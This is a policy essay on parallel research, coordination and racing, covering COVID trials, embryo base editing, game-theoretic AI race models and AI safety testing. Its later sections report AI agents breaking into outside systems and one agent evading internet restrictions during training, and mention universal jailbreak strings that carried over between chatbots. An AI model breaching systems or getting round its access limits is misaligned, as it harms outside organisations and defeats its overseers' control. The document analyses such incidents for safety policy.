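Laboratories sometimes repeat a result that nobody doubts. If ten countries each pay to show that a well-studied drug raises blood pressure, they learn almost nothing, although the work may give their students some practice.

Checking a result that could be wrong is much more useful. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising claims, of which 20 are true. Their studies confirm 80% of the true claims and, by chance, 5% of the false ones, so they announce 16 true results and 4 false ones. If a second team independently tests the same 20 results, it will on average confirm 12.8 of the true ones and 0.2 of the false ones. Duplicating the studies therefore raises the chance that a confirmed claim is true from 80% to more than 98%.

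Teams may also pursue the same goal by different methods. One country might try to prevent memory loss with a drug while another tries a brain implant. If the drug fails, the implant may still work.

### How many attempts are worth making

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success, whatever happens to the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

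If *p* is 0.3, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success, and five give 83%. Each extra attempt helps less than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points, and the fifth adds about 7.

The same formula applies to accidents. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of serious harm, five carry a 9.6% chance that at least one causes it. The fifth attempt adds about 7.2 points to the chance of success and 1.8 points to the chance of harm, so it is worth making only if the harm would be less than about four times as large as the benefit of success. The first attempt would be worth making even if the harm were almost fifteen times as large. The more dangerous a technology is, the sooner countries should stop adding attempts.

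These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, but teams often read the same papers and use the same tools. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method is sound. If it is, each team using it succeeds 60% of the time, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each team still has a 30% chance overall, but five teams now have only a 49% chance of at least one success, barely more than the 47% for three teams. If a shared method gives all five programmes the same hidden flaw, the chance of any accident drops back to 2%, but an accident would hurt people in all five countries at once.

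Secrecy takes away most of the benefit. If all five countries hide their results, each has only its own 30% chance of success, rather than an 83% chance of learning from at least one success. Failures are worth sharing too, because a sixth country that doesn't know about them may fund the same failed approach again or cause another injury.

How far the harm can spread also matters. If an accident affects only the country that caused it, each country accepts a 2% risk from its own attempt in return for a share in an 83% chance of success. If an accident affects the whole world, everyone bears the 9.6% risk, including people in countries that made no attempt. The unilateralist's curse makes such attempts more likely.

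### Why countries may experiment too little, or too differently

A well-known American argument for separate experiments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that people have since used his remark in the Court to defend letting states decide on matters such as physician-assisted suicide and medical marijuana.

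The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that states would want to run the experiments, a question Brandeis did not ask. A politician who tries something new may lose the next election if it fails. If it works, politicians elsewhere can copy it without having taken the risk. Each therefore has a reason to free-ride by waiting for someone else to go first.

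A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Ten countries could each gain $100 million from a better way to detect side effects of memory drugs. Each attempt to develop one costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of success, and every country can copy a successful method. The first country expects to gain $30 million from its attempt, before costs, so it goes ahead. A second country's attempt matters only if the first fails, so it is worth $21 million to that country, just above the cost. A third country's attempt would be worth only $14.7 million to it, so it waits, even though that attempt would be worth $147 million to the ten countries together. Eight attempts would be best for the group, but countries deciding separately will make only two.

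The free-riding argument applies only when others can easily copy a success. It explains little about the development of frontier AI models, because a company that builds a better model can sell it and keep its methods secret. It explains more about AI safety research, since much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it.

Countries may also try the wrong things. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models districts that want somewhat different policies. Each district decides whether to experiment and which policy to try, then sees what worked elsewhere and can adopt it. If the districts cared about their joint welfare, they would try fairly similar policies, because a success in one would then be useful to the others. In the model, districts that decide for themselves try dissimilar policies instead.

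Suppose two countries need a system for approving AI used in hospitals, and one cares more about privacy while the other cares more about speed. A system halfway between their preferences would suit both fairly well. But if the first country tries that system, the second may wait and copy it, leaving the first with no alternative to borrow if its own attempt fails. The first country therefore has a reason to choose a design the second would dislike, so that the second runs its own experiment. Both countries then run experiments, but neither can make much use of the other's results.

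Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let the districts experiment separately and have a central government bring their policies into line only afterwards. Each district wants the centre to choose that district's policy for everyone, so it has a stronger reason to experiment and to pick a policy the others could accept. If the centre imposed one policy at the start, the districts would not compete in this way. In an earlier version, Callander and Harstad (2013) call the centre "clumsy" because it makes everyone's final policies alike even though their preferences differ. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander responds to readers who might see this as meddling by saying that central guidance lets the states work as laboratories "to their maximum effect".

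Their result supports neither permanent separation nor a common rule from the outset. It is also hard to apply between countries, because no world government exists to choose the best policy. Governments could promise to review their separate systems in five years and adopt the best one, but a country that disliked the choice could withdraw. The disadvantages of a single policy also depend on how much people disagree. Many people would object to a common list of traits that parents may choose, but few to a common form for recording genetic edits.

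Brandeis was describing experiments "without risk to the rest of the country," and that condition also limits what countries can test in parallel. They can safely compare ways to inspect fertility clinics and drop the ones that don't work, but they can't safely compare ways to contain an AI system that might escape human control.

### Treatments, vaccines and the genome

The COVID-19 pandemic tested uncoordinated research on a large scale. In *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021), Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration examined more than 2,000 arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment) of treatment trials. Only about 5% of the arms were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the patients who get it should not start out healthier than those who don't.

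Britain's RECOVERY trial shows what researchers could learn with more patients. Doctors in about 175 hospitals followed one simple plan and randomly assigned patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. In June 2020, about three months after the trial began, its organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of patients given the drug died, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care. The benefit was much larger among patients on ventilators.

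A hospital with 100 patients in each group could not have found this difference. It would have expected about 23 deaths with the drug and 26 without, a gap that chance often produces. If twenty hospitals each run such a trial in their own way, all twenty results may well be inconclusive. The formula for independent attempts is misleading here because each small trial has almost no chance of success, while one trial of the same total size could have a good chance.

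RECOVERY, though, was a national trial that Britain could start without other governments' agreement, and doctors around the world used the results. It is good evidence for coordination among hospitals but much weaker evidence for coordination among governments. Separate trials need not be wasted, either. The World Health Organization arranged for researchers in several countries to pool seven steroid trials covering 1,703 critically ill patients, and the combined results supported RECOVERY's finding. The researchers could do this because they had measured similar outcomes and were willing to share their data.

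Covid-19 vaccines are a better example of the benefits of parallel work, because the teams tried different methods. The United States alone backed six candidates using three technologies. Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna used messenger RNA, and their vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in the main trials. CureVac also used messenger RNA, but its vaccine was only about half as effective. The University of Queensland stopped work on its vaccine because it caused false positives in HIV tests. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, gave up on both of its candidates. A world committee choosing a single vaccine in early 2020 might easily have chosen one of Merck's.

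The variety of vaccines also helped when the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, which both used a modified adenovirus, were found to cause dangerous blood clots in rare cases. Denmark dropped both and continued with the messenger RNA vaccines. Although the teams were competitors, they had all started from the virus's genome, which Chinese scientists had published in January 2020.

The race to sequence the human genome had similar benefits, along with a drawback. Laboratories in the public Human Genome Project divided the genome among themselves, then mapped and sequenced it section by section. In 1998 Craig Venter's company Celera set out to finish faster by breaking up the whole genome at once and using computers to reassemble the pieces. The public project then moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and both groups announced a draft in June 2000. Competition seems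 to have saved a couple of years, and Celera tested a method that researchers later used widely.

The two attempts were not independent, however. The public project posted new sequences online within a day, and Celera used them in its own assembly while restricting access to its own data. The economist Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the genes concerned by about 20 to 30%, which offset some of the benefit of the second attempt.

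### Two studies of edited embryos

In the closest recent example for enhancement, two teams reported in the same month of 2026 that they had used base editing in human embryos. Neither team started a pregnancy.

On 1 June, before peer review, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, the work from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University mentioned earlier. To learn how early embryos repair the different kinds of DNA damage that CRISPR and base editing cause, the team aimed both tools at the same targets, PCSK9 and two genes that help make fetal haemoglobin, and then examined individual cells.

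The researchers found 119 chromosome breaks, 25 of them at the targeted sites, in 23 cells from the CRISPR embryos. After base editing, the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells examined. The form of the base editor strongly affected how the embryos developed. When the researchers injected fertilised eggs with RNA instructions for making the editor, none of the 19 embryos grew beyond the first few cell divisions. When they injected the finished protein, about a third developed normally for several days.

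They also found two serious problems. Seven of the nine embryos in which they compared several cells were mosaic, meaning the edit differed from cell to cell. A fertilised egg has already copied its chromosomes by the time of the injection, so the editor has to change four copies of the gene instead of two. Jerabek and colleagues thought editing earlier would help and injected some eggs at fertilisation, but they had too few results to tell. The editor also changed DNA in the wrong places. How often it did so depended on the guide, the short piece of RNA that directs the editor to its target. The guide for the haemoglobin genes led to edits at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, while the guide for PCSK9 led to edits at only one, in fewer than 1% of the DNA readings.

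Kathy Niakan's team at the University of Cambridge published the second study on 25 June. To find out what the gene NANOG does, they disabled it with a base editor and grew the embryos for up to six and a half days. Without NANOG, the cells that would form the body did not develop properly, but those that would form the placenta and yolk sac still appeared. In mice, losing the gene disrupts the yolk sac as well, so the team could not have learned this from animals.

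The Cambridge study also helped with mosaicism, a problem the Columbia study had left open. Niakan's team injected the editor together with the sperm. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to base editing revealing role of master gene (NANOG)*, Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute says that this largely avoided mosaicism, though Hunt reports that both teams found some mosaic embryos and some edits in the wrong places. A funder looking only at the words "base editing in human embryos" might have refused to pay for both studies, but they addressed different questions about different genes.

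The two studies share a possible weakness because both teams used adenine base editors. If these editors cause damage that neither team's tests could detect, the agreement between the studies is less reassuring than it looks.

The Columbia team's later work is a good reason for caution. The title of their June paper described editing "without chromosomal alterations". *Nature* published the reviewed version on 9 September, and its title, as given in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), omits that phrase. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* warns that the technique isn't safe for clinical use. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), which carries the university's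 full account, reports that base editing did cause large deletions, though much less often than CRISPR.

The June data could not have ruled this out. When an event does not occur in *n* independent observations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The team found no large deletions at PCSK9 in 124 samples, so the true rate could have been as high as about 2.4%. The samples came from only 40 embryos, and cells from one embryo are not independent, so the rate could have been higher still. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* warns regulators against treating base editing as simply a safer CRISPR, and the change between June and September supports that advice.

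Larger combined studies would find rare damage sooner, so earlier researchers may have wasted effort by working separately. In 2017, *Highly efficient base editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* reported successful edits in 8 of 19 abnormal embryos, which had an extra set of chromosomes. Two years later, *Human cleaving embryos enable robust homozygotic nucleotide substitutions by base editors* called another team's conclusions "untenable", partly because that team had used so few embryos. By 2022, *Human 8-cell embryos enable efficient induction of disease-preventive mutations without off-target effect* had described edits to PCSK9 itself, using a different type of editor at a later stage of growth. The variety of methods was useful, but if the teams had also agreed to run the same safety checks and report them in the same form, someone could have combined their results, as the steroid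 researchers did.

An agreement of that kind would not require British and American law to match. Niakan's team worked under a licence from the British fertility regulator. The Columbia researchers worked under their university's ethics committee, and IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) says the institute's technology transfer office and then its foundation funded the project. But better-organised research would not remove the objection of people who think it wrong to destroy embryos, for whom each additional study makes matters worse.

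Publication also carries a risk, because anyone can use the results. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of base editing, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports her fear that the work is a gateway to enhancement and may have broken an unwritten agreement among scientists. Egli expects the opposite, because his team has now shown the risks clearly. Mosaic embryos and large deletions would probably deter a responsible clinic, but a company determined to sell enhancement could use the paper as a list of problems to solve. The case for publishing still seems stronger, because doctors and parents need to know about these risks, and a company that ignored them would harm its customers'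 children.

### When AI companies repeat each other's safety tests

Companies that build advanced AI test whether their models will deceive users, help someone make a weapon or ignore instructions to stop. Each company does much of this testing separately and publishes only part of what it finds. Suppose three companies have models with the same hidden flaw, and each company's tests have a 40% chance of finding it. If they share their findings, there is a 78% chance that all three learn about the flaw before release. If they don't, each has only its own 40% chance, and a company whose tests miss the flaw may release its model even though a competitor already knows about it.

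Several companies' models can have the same flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of odd-looking text that made a chatbot answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI and Google, although they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude. A company that had discovered such an attack and kept it secret would have left its competitors' users exposed.

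Sharing can also expose each developer's models to tests that its own staff did not design. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were more likely than its own to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. But the models were already publicly available, so the tests came too late to affect the decision to release them.

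Companies have some good reasons to withhold details of their safety tests. A detailed description of a successful attack helps attackers, and if test questions become public, developers may accidentally train on them and make a model look safer than it is. Neither reason justifies hiding the fact that a model failed. A company could tell its competitors and a government testing body what kind of failure it found, and show the exact questions to only a few people.

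It would be a mistake to go further and replace all the separate tests with a single international one. In the example above, three independent tests all miss the flaw about 22% of the time. If the companies relied on one common test of the same quality, all three would miss it 60% of the time. A common minimum test could still be useful for companies that would otherwise do very little testing, as long as the others kept running their own tests and shared their results with one another.

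## Does competition between countries make each less careful?

An AI company loses little by sharing a test result, but it can lose a lot by holding back a model to fix the flaw that the test found, because competitors use the time to catch up. A government that orders such a delay gives other countries the same opportunity. Countries might therefore take risks that they would avoid if they had no competitors.

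A country could take a dangerous step for either of two reasons, which people often confuse. In a race, it knows the step is dangerous but takes it anyway for fear of losing. The unilateralist's curse requires only that one country honestly underestimate the danger, even without fear or rivalry. If it stopped caring who came first, a racing country would slow down, while an overoptimistic one would carry on. Better relations between governments would therefore ease a race but would not correct an honest mistake.

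### How a small lead limits safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a simple mathematical model of the argument about racing. Several teams, which could equally be countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

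Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Competition can lower safety even when developers are not reckless. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect developers in a race to spend less on safety research, resist delays for installing and testing controls, and avoid controls that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse.

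Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. The rival therefore compares two values:

Overtaking the leader: just under *s* − Δ

Holding back: *s*(1 − *e*)

The rival holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Otherwise it must limit its safety to Δ/*e*, because any more care would make it worthwhile for the rival to cut corners and overtake.

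With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a country's lead or enmity on these scales. The model also assumes that anyone willing to go slowly enough can be completely safe. People who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence would reject that assumption.

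Doubling the lead to 0.4 would do as much good as halving the enmity. People who want their country to stay well ahead can therefore cite the model, as can people who want rivals to make peace. But two countries can both become less hostile, while only one can be well ahead, and a country that tries hard to widen its lead may well frighten its rival and raise the enmity.

The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other. The table shows this chance, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 1 and capability can vary twice as much as safety.

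| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When every team's capability is public, for example, the leader tends to have a smaller lead if there are more teams. But adding teams lowers the chance when each team knows only its own capability and precautions make little difference to speed. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capability can vary ten times as much as safety, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

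More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that can't tell the contest is close has less reason to cut corners. The researchers think we can do little to bring this ignorance about, and would rather build trust, share technology and encourage teams to merge. This supports the joint projects described earlier.

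### Can rivals see each other slow down?

Later models suggest that whether greater openness makes a race more dangerous depends on the kind of race. If it does, treaties that require countries to disclose their AI programmes would be a bad idea.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also models races in which a small lead only improves a country's chances. It finds that the race usually becomes more dangerous as a small lead becomes more decisive. A country has little reason to skip a month of tests if finishing a month earlier hardly affects who wins.

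Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing rivals' capabilities leads countries to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but gives them more reason to cut corners if they learn they are close. Under the formula above, a country that discovers its lead is 0.6 rather than 0.2 has room for three times as much safety.

The countries in these models can't observe and respond to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually choose how fast to advance while knowledge about safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a shared disaster, which becomes more likely as the gap widens. If the danger, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low, racing is the only stable outcome. If all three are high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which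 both firms hold back. In between, the firms could settle into either.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more difficulty sustaining a slow pace if they can hide their latest capabilities for a while. This is probably because a firm keeps its promise to go slowly partly out of concern that a competitor would notice a breach and speed up too. If the competitor won't notice for six months, breaking the promise gives the firm a six-month head start. Programmes to build advanced AI last for years, so this model seems closer to governments' situation than a contest in which everyone chooses once. It suggests that once countries have some agreement to hold back, openness would help sustain it, even if openness might have made a one-off race worse.

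Greater danger doesn't necessarily make rivals stop. In the main version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping removes the danger, so firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. But if the systems already built stay dangerous, a firm gains less by stopping. It then weighs the profit from the next step against only the danger that step adds, and a firm that already expects a disaster has little to lose by continuing. If this is right, a government that wants a halt should seek one before dangerous systems are in use.

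It is also unclear whether leaders or laggards are more likely to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to make unsafe choices when they were losing. However, this finding came from an exploratory analysis, not a planned one, and each player's risky choices endangered only that player. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a more reassuring result. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This does not hold if the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is strong.

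How careful countries are depends a lot on how their governments compare defeat with disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, gives separate values to living under a technologically supreme rival and to losing control of a superintelligence. A leader who treats the two as equally bad has an enmity of 1 and will accept almost any risk to avoid coming second. But citizens of a defeated country would usually still be alive, and the country might one day recover. If leaders believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, their enmity should be well below 1.

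### When the most optimistic country decides

The unilateralist's curse can do harm even if every government is peaceful and cares only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the planet for everyone.

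The formula used earlier for parallel experiments also gives the chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead. Even if each of twenty actors has only a 5% chance of doing so, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With two actors, it is just under 10%. National laws prevent a lone scientist from deciding for a country, but they don't solve this problem because the most optimistic government can still make a decision that affects the whole world.

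The formula again assumes that governments err independently, but governments that consult the same experts will tend to be wrong together. If all twenty always agreed, the chance of a wrong decision would be 5%, the same as for one country. The true figure is probably between 5% and the formula's result, but nobody knows exactly what it is.

A careful government could correct for the curse by itself. Before acting, it could ask whether it would still go ahead if it learned that every other capable country had studied the question and declined. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large a benefit an actor should expect before acting, in units of the typical error in its estimate. A lone actor can go ahead if it expects any benefit at all, but with two actors, each should wait until it expects a benefit of 0.54, and with four, a benefit of 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't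 So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not affect every group of actors, since those who allow for their own fallibility will act cautiously. Governments may find this hard, because a minister would have trouble telling voters that the country's own experts favour a treatment but are probably wrong because other countries' experts disagree.

Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. Suppose twenty countries must all agree to a step that would be good for the world, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one refusal blocks the step is 64%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and to a treaty that can't take effect until every signatory has ratified it. Governing heritable genome editing by unanimous consent might prevent some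 reckless uses but also lose many good treatments.

Majority voting avoids both problems if mistakes are independent. At least eleven of the twenty countries would then have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. In reality, shared mistakes would make a wrong majority far more likely. Countries would also have to agree on who may vote. If only those able to take the step could vote, countries that thought it dangerous and never developed the ability would have no say, and neither would the many others that would suffer if it went wrong.

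Scientists have occasionally acted together without governments. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The halt held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But the halt lasted only months, and few companies had money at stake then.

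*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often made the world better. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Their clear example of a failure is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits to hunt in 1859, and whose rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

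The objection is more persuasive for steps that people can reverse. Doctors can stop using a maverick's vaccine if it fails, and everyone can adopt it if it succeeds. Over many attempts, the successes may well outweigh the failures. But the successes of other mavericks could not make up for a step that ended civilisation.

### Is there a race to enhance?

The racing model fits human enhancement poorly, at least between countries, because a country gains little by being first. A country's workforce spans about 45 years of births. If one country began editing all its embryos in 2030 and another waited until 2035, the second would lack edited workers from five years of births, or about one in nine of its eventual workforce. Even that small gap would require everyone in the first country to have children by IVF, which is very unlikely. The second country could also learn from the first's mistakes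 and start with a better technique. In the model's terms, neither decisiveness nor enmity would be high, so rivalry would give governments little reason to rush safety trials.

Racing between countries is a more serious concern for military drugs, and perhaps one day for implants, than for changes to embryos, which take much longer to have an effect. A drug that keeps a pilot awake tonight could affect tomorrow's battle, and a commander may care less about addiction ten years later. In the Second World War, the German army gave its soldiers methamphetamine, and Britain and the United States gave amphetamine to aircrew.

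Competition between people could be stronger than competition between countries. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines that enhancements improve as fast as consumer electronics, so that a state-of-the-art enhancement looks clumsy within five years. A person can replace an old phone but not an edit made when they were an embryo. In this "enhanced rat race", as Sparrow calls it, each group of young adults would be at its most competitive for only two or three years before younger people with newer enhancements began to outcompete it.

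Whether an enhancement is an absolute good or a positional one matters here. Good health is an absolute good, because a healthy person benefits even if everyone else is healthy too. Height is a positional good for someone trying out for a basketball team, because it helps only if others are shorter. Many enhancements would be both. Greater intelligence, for example, would help someone understand the world and also beat other candidates for a job. Sparrow argues that people who want an enhancement only for its absolute benefits would still lose out later, when they had to compete with younger people who had better versions.

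Each parent would then have a good reason to enhance a child, because an unenhanced child would be even worse off. Yet all of them might prefer that nobody could. Sparrow therefore thinks it could be rational for people to agree to prohibit enhancements that cannot be updated and whose positional harm exceeds their absolute benefit. He doesn't claim that this applies to every enhancement. If significant improvements took decades, people would fall behind about as gradually as they do now with age, and might accept that as a fair exchange for the benefits.

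Sparrow writes about people of different ages rather than countries, and his argument is weaker for countries. Parents may feel they can't wait, because a child gets only one chance at an embryo edit, but a government can wait and give the latest version to children born in later years. A national law could stop much of the rat race within a country, although it would be hard to stop parents from going abroad.

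The unilateralist's curse is a bigger problem for enhancement than racing is. Many countries have clinics that could start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and one willing doctor is enough. He Jiankui went ahead in 2018 when most of his colleagues would have advised against it. He may have wanted fame as well as to do good, so his case isn't a pure example of the curse, but it shows how little others' caution matters when anyone can act alone. A reckless clinic can't endanger everyone, though, so the world can tolerate more of these mistakes than it could with superintelligence, and a universal veto would be harder to justify.

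### What AI companies did in 2026

AI developers have far more reason to hurry than fertility clinics, and in February 2026 one of them openly changed its policy because of competition. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions for more capable models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the new version drops that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the racing model predicts, since a developer with no lead risks losing the race if it is careful.

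Anthropic would presumably argue in its defence that pausing alone does little good if less careful companies continue. In the model, a more careful team that drops out does let another team win. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all believe it, none will pause.

Companies nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity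 tests* (July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, although no treaty required this pause or the earlier ones. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

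*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and claims that "Voluntary pauses fail to materialize". Some did in 2026, but they are only modest evidence against the paper's wider argument. The summer pauses lasted weeks and covered part of each company's work. They also followed accidents that had already embarrassed the companies and could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, so the companies had selfish reasons to stop. They wouldn't have had those reasons if the danger fell mainly on other people or lay years ahead. Waiting for an accident is also a poor policy for a system that might escape human control, because there may be no chance to pause afterwards.

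Some people in the industry wanted to coordinate the pace of AI development. Laboratory staff called for this in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment.

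The companies individually promised the step that would delay them least, and left slowing down to a joint effort. This is consistent with them being willing to hold back if their competitors did, but also with leading companies favouring a slower industry because they are already ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to catch up, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). But he also pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security.

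The record therefore suggests only that competition made at least one company less willing to promise caution in advance, but did not keep two from pausing when their own systems misbehaved. We still do not know whether any company would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

### Would governments behave the same way?

A government could end the race among its own companies by slowing them all down together, but it would still have to consider foreign companies. Unlike a company, it also has military reasons to continue, and it can keep an accident secret more easily. We can learn little from the pauses of 2026 about how a government would weigh these things.

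The space race is more informative. In January 1967, a fire killed three American astronauts during a ground rehearsal. Three months later, the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 even though its uncrewed test flights had gone badly, and the pilot died when the parachute failed. Both countries had apparently taken risks to reach the Moon first. But each then independently stopped flying crews for about a year and a half while it fixed its spacecraft. Like the AI companies, they stopped after a visible accident that had hurt their own side.

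The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also paused nuclear weapons testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, but when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks. The governments were evidently willing to hold back only as long as their main rivals did, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Dasdan gives the example of Russia and Ukraine, which went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about controlling such weapons. This shows how quickly states can escalate, but it is weaker evidence about whether countries in peacetime would risk a catastrophe that would also kill their own people. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and a drone that malfunctions doesn't endanger the world.

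*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would create three dangers: one country might fall behind, the rivalry might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. The fear of falling behind would make loss of control more likely, because it would leave researchers less time to learn how to control AI, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. The paper also connects racing with the unilateralist's curse: even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine what happens to everyone.

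They doubt, however, that the two countries are racing to superintelligence yet. Neither has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. This is useful evidence but not conclusive, since a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it.

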